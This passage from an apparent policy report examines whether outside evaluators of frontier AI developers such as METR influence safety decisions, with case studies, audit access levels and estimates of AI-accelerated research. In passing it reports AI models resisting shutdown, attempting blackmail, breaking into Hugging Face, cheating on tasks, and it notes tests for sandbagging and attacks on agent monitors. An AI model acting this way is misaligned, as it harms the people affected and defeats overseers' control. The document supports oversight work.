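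Opponents also complain about what evaluators leave out. They searched evaluators' websites for "extinction" and found no results at the UK AI Security Institute, one at Apollo Research and two at METR. They think policymakers infer from this that the situation isn't urgent. A word count is a crude measure, and METR's reviews discuss catastrophe at length. But a minister's adviser who reads only that METR agrees the risk is low won't learn that its chief executive considers even a 1% risk of takeover unacceptable.

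One commenter went further and suggested that it might be kinder to share mainly the facts that make people more concerned, since truthfully telling a non-expert that a particular model can't yet cause a particular disaster may leave them too relaxed about AI in general. The commenter admitted that this was a shaky basis for decisions. It would be a serious mistake for a reviewer, because an evaluator known to withhold reassuring results would have no credibility left when it found something alarming.

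Reviewers' main reply is that a developer can still publish its report if they refuse to take part. If METR had turned Anthropic down in the spring, the company could still have said publicly that the risk was very low, and the public might never have learned that one of the sixteen survey answers was missing. The forum post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report* explains that its author reads such reports closely to hold developers to high standards when they argue that their models are safe. Outsiders can also review without accepting a developer's terms. Reed and colleagues worked from public system cards, and no company could veto what they wrote.

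Published findings also give campaigners something to quote. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, agrees with the opponents about most of the danger and thinks even holding AI progress at today's pace could be a win. But Benton doubts there will be political will for restraint while the public can't see what is happening inside the companies, and left Anthropic to join METR for that reason. As evidence of the danger, the essay links to METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

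ControlAI's practice partly supports Benton. The organization has sometimes cited evaluators' studies, though it prefers direct warnings from leading scientists, a report by the research group Palisade on models resisting shutdown, and Anthropic's own experiments in which models attempted blackmail. So campaigners find technical evidence useful but don't think they need to partner with a developer to get it. The blackmail results fit this argument poorly, however, because Anthropic itself produced them.

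### Bengio's call to employees

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), addressed to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He says he spent years playing down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to continue research he loved, and he asks his readers whether they are doing the same.

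He doesn't condemn those who stay. He grants that employees have far more information and resources than the public and can use them to do good. But he thinks safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument about less careful rivals. He writes that each American company believes it must develop the technology first because only it will use the technology morally. He still thinks Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei haven't done enough, although both gave speeches at the UN Security Council very similar to his own.

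Bengio is writing to employees and doesn't ask outside reviewers to stop. Part of his reasoning might apply to them, since a favourable review could also make the next model easier to ship, but an outsider can publish a finding that makes the model harder to ship. Benton had left Anthropic a few weeks earlier to become an outside evaluator, and nothing in Bengio's plea argues against that choice.

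He has an interest in who answers his appeal, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he tells readers that it needs people like them. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. His interest doesn't make his argument wrong, and he was warning about AI before he founded LawZero. A large exodus from the companies could also hurt outside review, because METR relies on their staff to answer its questions and notice when an official answer is mistaken.

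### A halt, a licence and what would change minds

ControlAI and PauseAI want governments to stop the most dangerous development. Others would allow it under licence. *Shifting the burden of proof* proposes a system like American drug regulation, in which a company does the research, documents the risks and waits for the government's approval before selling anything. It doesn't claim that such a system is more likely than not. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until he quit, wants AI companies to be run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

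Readers of the drug proposal argued about whether drug regulation was the right model. People blame drug regulators for keeping good medicines from patients as well as for approving bad ones, but they seldom complain that aviation is too safe. One reader thought AI regulators would also be blamed for withholding benefits, because the public would notice what it was missing. Advocates of licensing should probably expect that criticism from the start.

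A licensing office would still need people who can read a developer's argument and find the step that fails. Supporters of evaluation say they are building this expertise now, and that lawmakers will find it easier to require a test that already exists. Opponents answer that the same money and talent would do more good if they went into getting the law passed, but neither side has measured the effect.

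Opponents complain that no outside evaluation has ever stopped a model, but their own approach should have to pass a similar test. ControlAI's supporters point to briefings for more than 150 British representatives and two debates in the House of Lords. That attention is worth having, but it doesn't yet restrict what anyone can build. In the comments on *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, one reader objected that even the signatures of 35 members of parliament weren't good evidence that the approach worked.

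Opponents rarely say what would change their minds, but their argument implies some answers. They should think better of outside review if a reviewer's finding led a developer to drop a model it had wanted to release. OpenAI's decision to pause some of its frontier development in August doesn't count, since Axios attributes it to the Hugging Face break-in. A law that kept models off the market until a reviewer approved them would answer most of the objection about the burden of proof, and so would a reliable way to determine the upper limit of what a model can do.

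Reviewers should also be willing to change their minds. If companies or ministers regularly cited favourable reviews as a reason not to pass binding rules, the opponents would be right about an important harm. Researchers could look for such citations in parliamentary debates and in companies' submissions to lawmakers.

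## Do developers act on what outsiders find?

The largest study of this question found little public sign that developers act on what outsiders find. The study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), comes from the Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two colleagues looked for developers' responses to outside evaluations of their models. They found a specific public response from the developer to only 25 of the 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk, and none to the other 154 (86%).

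The study's 86% figure measures something narrower than the share of safety warnings that AI companies ignore. A developer can change a good deal in response to outsiders without affecting the figure.

### What counted as a response

Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse test results that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a real hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Using those frameworks made sense because a company can't easily dismiss a risk that its own industry has promised to watch for. Of the 211 findings, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

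They then checked whether the company had responded. To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and it had to be proportionate to the risk. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly to the finding.

Suppose a university team shows that a model gives usable advice on making a toxin. The study counts the developer as acting on this finding if it retrains the model to refuse and credits the team in its next system card. The same retraining doesn't count if the card mentions only "improved refusals". Adding the team's questions to the developer's own tests or rewriting its risk report doesn't count either, because neither is a mitigation. The study mostly measures outsiders' influence on safeguards, rather than on wording, tests, or decisions to train or release.

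A missing record therefore doesn't prove that nothing happened. Let *q* be the share of the 154 findings that developers dealt with adequately but without saying so, or without crediting anyone. The true response rate is then

$$\frac{25 + 154q}{179}$$

which is 14% if *q* is zero, 57% if it is a half, and 91% if it is nine-tenths. The study can't tell us which is closest. Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence of developers consistently responding in a way that others can attribute and verify.

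Developers have some decent reasons to keep quiet. Describing a fix may help attackers find what it doesn't cover. One round of retraining may also address dozens of flaws, so nobody at the company connects it with a particular report. Other reasons are less respectable, such as not wanting to admit that an outsider found what the company's own testers had missed. *Unmitigated* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies disclose AI risks, has the same difficulty and warns that relying on public documents has probably led it to underestimate what companies do. It also notes that a company may acknowledge a risk without doing anything effective about it, so public documents can also make companies seem to do more than they do.

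I still expect companies to publicise many of their fixes, particularly when the original finding made the news. So silence about a well-known flaw is stronger evidence of inaction than silence about an obscure one. A company that fixes a flaw quietly also fails to inform the customers and governments who need to know whether the problem still exists.

Governments rarely compelled developers to act. Casper and colleagues documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for response and follow-up, modelled on those of oversight bodies in other industries.

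### Twenty-two recommendations on gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is much better documented than most cases. In August 2025 the company released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, and the developer can't take it back. OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make the larger model. It trained a version to comply with harmful requests and to do as well as possible at biology or hacking, a process it called malicious fine-tuning. It then tested whether the result reached its High capability threshold.

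OpenAI showed an early draft of its method to METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had labelled highly urgent.

The most useful changes concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must identify what is wrong with a laboratory procedure. According to METR (2025), the test mattered so much because OpenAI's earlier model o3, which was close to the High threshold, had beaten experts on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA. If ProtocolQA was flawed, OpenAI might misjudge whether a model belonged above the threshold.

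OpenAI made two changes in response. It added procedures with deliberate errors to the training data, so that its simulated attacker could prepare the model for this kind of task. It also added a similar test built from procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that weren't available online, so models were much less likely to have seen the answers. This test had 52 procedures with three questions each. Every model OpenAI tried, including the maliciously trained one, scored below 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI still concluded that gpt-oss-120b didn't reach High, but it now had better evidence.

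OpenAI also revised the text to clarify what it assumed about an attacker's money and skills, explain how it had calculated the experts' scores, and separate questions the model refused to answer from those it got wrong.

OpenAI declined three of the highly urgent recommendations and gave its reasons:

- One was to run all the tests with "best-of-N" software, which has the model try a task several times and keeps the best attempt. OpenAI had already done some of this elsewhere and expected little gain from repeating everything.
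- Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI said the test provided a unique safety signal, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
- The third was to estimate how much an attacker could gain by using an open model to fill in wherever a closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models hardly ever refused the harmless substitute tasks in its tests, so the comparison would reveal little about real attacks.

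These are reasonable answers, although "out of scope for this release" mostly postpones the question. OpenAI doesn't explain in the card why it declined the other eight recommendations, which the reviewers considered less urgent.

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as incorporated, while METR counted eight as implemented and one as partially addressed. They differ on METR's request for clear criteria for deciding that a model is High. OpenAI's card lists this as done because the company had clarified some text and explained why it was keeping ProtocolQA, but OpenAI hadn't published the criteria. It first told METR that it decided through a holistic process, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", which it didn't share. METR's description seems more accurate, since readers still can't tell what result would have made gpt-oss-120b High.

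The totals also don't quite match. METR called six of its 17 recommendations highly urgent. That leaves five from the other two reviewers, but OpenAI's total of 12 would require six highly urgent ones from them. Somebody must have counted or labelled at least one item differently. The discrepancy hardly matters for safety, but it is a reason not to put much weight on an exact adoption rate, even in a case this well documented.

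### What OpenAI didn't ask the reviewers

OpenAI set the scope of the review so that reviewers could influence little beyond wording and tests. It accepted recommendations about drawing out dangerous abilities or adding evaluations if they were relevant to catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version of its guidelines had also allowed recommendations about mitigations. METR suggested a mitigation anyway, as a low priority, and OpenAI didn't adopt it.

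METR also did not assess whether OpenAI should release the models. OpenAI wrote in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), its paper on the experiments, that the findings contributed to its decision to release the models. So the reviewers improved an analysis that helped to justify the release. They may have made the decision better informed, but we have no evidence that OpenAI would have decided differently without them.

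Within that scope, OpenAI was more willing to improve its existing experiments than to add new ones. By METR's count, it implemented five of seven recommendations on drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of six on additional evaluations. This is understandable with a release approaching, but it also means that reviewers can get a high adoption rate by recommending small changes.

### Nate Soares and Altman's essay

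In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay on how the company would approach artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI uses the term to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman had sent a draft to Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Soares later published his comments beside the draft and final wording, leaving out some of the draft at Altman's request.

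Several passages changed in the direction Soares had suggested:

- The draft said that deploying weaker systems first would "avoid" a situation with only one chance to get things right. Soares didn't think it would, and the final version says "minimize".
- Soares found a promise to change plans if the risks grew too vague. Altman specified that he meant plans for continuous deployment.
- Soares objected that research on AI's capabilities was running far ahead of research on making it safe. Altman added a sentence saying that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase.
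- Soares said that one idea about alignment basically wouldn't work unless early systems were already very aligned. Altman deleted the sentence.

The added sentence about the ratio is the most substantial of these, because someone could later ask whether OpenAI had lived up to it. But the essay gives no figure or date, so the company could easily defend itself.

Altman kept the strategy that Soares most disagreed with, including the passages on gradual transition and on sharing access and governance widely. Soares didn't believe that releasing systems gradually would smooth out the sharp changes he expected, and he thought that giving everyone access to early AGI could be like putting a nuclear bomb in every household. His impression was that Altman had cut or reworded sentences so that people with different views could accept them, but hadn't engaged enough with the arguments to change his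 mind about the important disagreements.

We can't credit Soares with every edit between the draft and the final version. The essay thanks nine other people by name for reviewing drafts, and some of them may have made the same points. Altman also edited at least four passages that Soares had approved, so he was revising for other reasons too. Soares most likely influenced the edits that answer a specific complaint, such as the clarification about which plans might change.

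Soares thought he was partly to blame, because mixing his objections with many notes of agreement might have made a major disagreement look minor. When he published the comments, he added blunter versions of several. Outsiders who comment on a draft could avoid this problem by saying at the top which objections rewording would not resolve.

### Named and unnamed companies in face analysis

An older case from another part of AI shows how outsiders can check for a company's response without relying on its announcements. The Gender Shades audit tested commercial software that classifies people as male or female from photographs. It named three companies, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (which sells Face++), whose products made many more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

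*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the same photographs. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. The new versions' error rates on darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower, a larger drop than for any other group, and their overall error rates were 5.7 to 8.3 points lower.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit hadn't covered:

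| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, August 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No | 8.66% | 31.37% |
| Kairos | No | 6.60% | 22.50% |

Amazon and Kairos both did significantly worse overall than the three companies named in the audit. If better technology throughout the industry had caused the named companies' improvement, Amazon and Kairos should have benefited too. The largest gains were also for the group that the audit had highlighted. This is good evidence that being named helped cause the improvement.

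But the design can't prove it, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round. To isolate the effect of naming, we would subtract the unnamed companies' improvement from the named companies' improvement:

$$(\text{named}_{\text{before}} - \text{named}_{\text{after}}) - (\text{unnamed}_{\text{before}} - \text{unnamed}_{\text{after}})$$

The unnamed companies' "before" figure is missing, but random guessing between two labels gives an error rate of 50%, which sets a rough limit. If Amazon's software had started there, it would have improved by about 19 points to reach 31%, slightly more than the smallest improvement among the named companies. So Amazon could have improved about as much as one of them, but only if its software had started out about as inaccurate as guessing.

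The auditors didn't choose at random which three companies to name, and those three may have been more inclined to fix such problems anyway. The companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used and could have tuned their software to similar ones.

It isn't clear how far the face analysis result applies to frontier developers. Fixing the errors gave the companies a better product to sell, and anyone with the photographs could check the fix. If an outsider finds that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, the remedy may make the model less useful or delay its release, and repeating the test could be expensive or dangerous. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which surveyed audits in finance, environmental protection and health, concluded that audits alone were unlikely to achieve accountability for algorithms. The Belfer results are closer to that conclusion than to the quick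 improvements in face analysis.

### Where each case falls

The table places these cases, and two from earlier in the report, at the highest level of influence for which there is evidence.

| Case | Highest level | Evidence that outsiders caused the change |
|---|---|---|
| Soares's comments on Altman's essay | 1. Wording | Draft and final text, though others also commented |
| METR's objection to the count in Anthropic's staff survey | 1. Wording | METR's question exposed the mistake and it expected a correction |
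| Stein-Perlman's request for a bug bounty | 2. Tests | Weak, because Anthropic had already promised one |
| Review of gpt-oss | 2. Tests | OpenAI lists the changes, and METR confirms most of those it had asked for |
| The 25 responses in the Belfer Center study | 3. Safeguards | Developers publicly attributed them to outside findings |
| Gender Shades | 3. Safeguards, by analogy | Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, but had no earlier figures for the unnamed companies |

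The first three levels all have documented examples. The third has 25 attributed mitigations, a respectable number and more than critics of outside evaluation might expect, even though 154 findings have none. Outsiders may also soon be able to produce better evidence at this level. METR reports that its staff spent three weeks in the spring attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents inside the company, and that a METR employee and one from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. If the companies said which ones they had fixed and METR then tried the same attacks again, readers could see what had been fixed and whether the fixes worked.

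None of these cases reaches the fourth level, because no developer in them has said that an outsider's finding made it postpone or cancel a model. Such decisions may have gone unreported, since a company that shelved a model after a bad private review would have little reason to announce it. But developers also rarely ask outsiders whether to release a model, so someone who wants influence at this level should start by getting that question into the scope of the review.

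### Ruling out changes that were already planned

The simplest way to check what a developer would have done without a review is to have it write a dated list of the changes it already plans and give the list to the reviewer before reading the review. If the developer later made a change that was in the review but not on the list, the reviewer could reasonably claim credit for it. Writing the list would take an afternoon, and it could stay confidential until after the release.

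Drafts can also show whether a developer acted on a review, if the reviewer is allowed to discuss them. METR's account of the gpt-oss review originally referred to differences between OpenAI's draft paper and the published one. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers pre-release drafts confidential. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but readers lost some of the most direct evidence of what the review had achieved.

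*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that developers publish a response to each assessment, stating which recommendations they will adopt, who is responsible and by when, followed by regular progress updates. This would make it much harder for a developer to drop a recommendation unnoticed. Readers still could not always tell whether the assessment had influenced the developer, because a company could "adopt" something it already planned to do. Its reasons for declining other recommendations may be more informative, since they show that someone at least considered the advice.

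Reviewers could test their influence more rigorously with a small experiment. They would write 20 low-urgency recommendations, send the developer ten chosen at random, and leave the other ten with a third party for two months. If the developer carried out six of the ten it had received and two of the ten it hadn't, the reviewers could reasonably claim credit for about four of the six. The result would be rough with so few recommendations, and reviewers should never hold back anything urgent. But several reviews run this way would give a much better estimate of the effect of outside advice than counting the recommendations that developers say they have adopted.

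## Can outsiders see enough to judge?

Whether outsiders can see enough depends on the claim. Anyone can check whether a company published its risk report on time, but checking whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's research is much harder. METR spent eleven weeks on that question in autumn 2026, with extensive internal data from Anthropic. It reached a rough answer and couldn't publish most of its best evidence.

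### Five levels of access

Outsiders with the least access see only a company's published documents, such as its framework, risk reports and system cards. They can check dates and promises, and whether a conclusion follows from the evidence given for it, but they have to assume that this evidence is accurate and reasonably complete. Zvi Mowshowitz read the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and thought slightly better of the company afterwards, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

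Sometimes the company doesn't know about a serious problem either. In that report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons. It had not noticed the gap earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Nobody could have found the gap by reading Anthropic's previous documents more carefully.

Outsiders with access to a model can test claims about what it can do and how well its safeguards resist attack. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. Testers learn more if they can also read the model's reasoning. When METR tested GPT-5, it had an AI system review that reasoning, and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also turned up many instances of the model cheating. But testing a model doesn't reveal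 how the company uses it internally or whether the company monitors that use.

Private documents and written answers let a reviewer check whether the public version is a fair summary, as METR did when it found the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey. They can also show whether a test result is misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assumptions made METR more confident that its GPT-5 results weren't misleading. The reviewer still relies on the company to answer truthfully.

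Reviewers can use interviews and internal data to check claims about the company itself, such as how much AI speeds up its staff. They can compare an official answer with what several employees say, and check both against the records.

Embedded assessors have a continuing presence at the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes assessors who observe models during training, follow decisions about those models, and talk directly to employees. They can check whether the company follows its procedures when nobody has prepared for a review.

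| Access | Example of a claim an outsider can check | What the outsider still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | The company reports on risk every three to six months | That the evidence is accurate and complete |
| Model access | The safeguards resist known attacks | How the company trained the model and uses it internally |
| Private documents and questions | The staff survey supports the conclusion | That the answers are honest |
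| Interviews and internal data | AI hasn't yet doubled the pace of research | That the company hasn't held back important records |
| Continuing presence | The company monitors the models its staff use | Whatever lies outside the agreed scope |

### How much confidence an audit deserves

A reviewer with a lot of access can still be wrong or deceived. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole company, including its security and how it makes decisions.

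- AAL-1 is the best that anyone did when the paper appeared in January 2026. The paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a fuller view of risk across the company. The paper sets it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

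METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports fall well short of the top level, because METR said its methods wouldn't work against a developer that tried to game them. Its autumn assessment at Anthropic arguably reached AAL-2 for the amount of information METR saw, though it covered only one question, not the whole company.

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more wouldn't be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They suggest that companies could share these details safely by letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or by having an AI system summarise material that no outsider may see. The public would get a redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would get the full one. The paper's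 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, who would gain work and influence if companies adopted the plan. That is a reason to examine closely who pays and appoints the auditors, but the argument about confidential details seems right, and Anthropic's August report illustrates it.

### Two versions of the August report

One section of Anthropic's report covers automated research and the risk that AI could speed up its own development faster than people can keep it safe. In the public version, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before, partly because its models had outgrown its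 best task-based tests.

METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a factor of just under two, which Anthropic suspected was too high. Even so, Anthropic wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

Strictly speaking, the two versions don't contradict each other, since Anthropic's best guess was below two in both. But the public wording drops the uncertainty. Suppose a company's best guess is 1.8, with a standard error of 0.4. If the errors follow a normal curve, the chance that the true figure is above two is

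$$P(\text{speed-up} > 2) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{2 - 1.8}{0.4}\right) \approx 31\%$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. These numbers are invented, but a reader who is told "not yet" would probably guess a good deal less than 31%. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

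The difference matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July. A model crosses the threshold when two things are true:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
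2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

METR published its review of this section on 5 November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called the early warning threshold. These conclusions are consistent because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low and the company has time to strengthen its protections. Research that moves twice as fast leaves less time to notice and fix whatever might cause a catastrophe, but it isn't a catastrophe in itself.

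Crossing the threshold can help trigger a required outside review, so the company's judgement about a number close to two could determine whether anyone had to check that judgement. Anthropic let METR check it, which is how the public learned about the private wording. Without that access, a careful reader could at most have noticed that the report gave no range and asked for one.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

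METR reviewed that section as part of a larger project on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The project ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on headcount, training compute and the use of AI inside the company. Anthropic also provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, its own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

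Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, although it could refuse individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, and relied on records and interviews. For models that were never released to the public, METR used the date when most employees got access, which put them on the same timeline as released models. An outsider who only watches launches would miss these models.

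Most of the team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) fairly summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, though the estimate is very uncertain.

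The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025, and the result depended a good deal on the method.

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
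| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed difficulty of the benchmark tasks. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. It offered two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

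Access changed the estimate less than one might expect. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI) that an Anthropic system card had already given a figure of about 1.7. The unreleased models mattered more for interpreting that figure. The newer internal models make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old pace, as someone could have argued from the released models alone.

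METR also had to work out how much of the speed-up was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

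*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year. If the pace does increase, reviews will go out of date faster. METR published its review of the August report 113 days after the report's cut-off date. At double its old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months. Brundage and colleagues want audits to state the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when one fails, which would be a sensible rule for these reviews.

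### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR had the right to say when the redactions affected its findings. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid speeding up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged on X that they made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR didn't endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

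Anthropic's reason has some merit. If the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing a guide to speeding it up would make the danger worse. But almost any good evidence about acceleration could help a rival, so the same reason could justify removing nearly all of it. Withholding this evidence also protects Anthropic's commercial interests. Readers can't tell which passages had to be removed for safety. Anthropic could at least have asked METR for its opinion on each one, as METR gave on five redactions in March.

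Heavy redaction may partly result from deeper access. A company that opens its training records will have more to hide from competitors than one that only answers questions about its monitoring. In its spring report on AI agents at four developers, METR was able to say that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Readers can examine the benchmark analysis and disagree with it, but they can't do the same for the claim that nothing obvious stands in the way of further acceleration, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. That seems right for a first attempt, though METR will find it harder to persuade sceptics if every later report is as heavily redacted.

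### What outsiders made of the public text

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report. Cotra concluded from the public text and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Cotra then asked how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Overall capabilities depend on training compute and on how efficiently a company's methods use it. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress, or three times as fast if compute and methods had each supplied half the earlier growth. Cotra allowed for a range of two to three times.

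The next step is from methods to labour. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling their speed doesn't double the rate of discovery. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, then

$$\text{speed-up in methods} = \sqrt{\text{speed-up in labour}}$$

and methods that improve two to three times as fast require labour that is four to nine times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which takes Cotra's estimate to roughly ten. This is close to the 12 in the Slack polls. Cotra stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, and the match with a poll that METR itself hardly trusted adds little.

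Cotra may well be right about the threshold, but both conditions leave room for doubt. The first compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic once improved 20% faster than in METR's baseline period, double the baseline rate would be only 1.67 times that earlier rate.

An outsider has challenged the second condition. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for *training* as the explanation, but experiments use compute as well. Tadepalli uses a model in which

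$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

In this model, making labour ten times as productive speeds up progress about 3.5 times. If the company also runs its experiments on ten times as much compute, progress speeds up tenfold, but part of that increase comes from the added compute. Tadepalli estimates that, after accounting for added compute, AI is responsible for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

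If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one, or to 1.5 times if it supplied 50%. The policy requires only that the doubling be *plausibly* due to AI, so Anthropic could cross the threshold on METR's figure and perhaps even on Tadepalli's. Knowing how much compute Anthropic uses for experiments would help most, but Anthropic treats information about its compute as commercially sensitive. Without that figure, outsiders could improve the argument but couldn't settle it.

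### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, after details emerged of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Ten days after his pledge, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

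OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI says that, depending on the assessment, it will share saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and discussions with the staff responsible.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, then two public reports |
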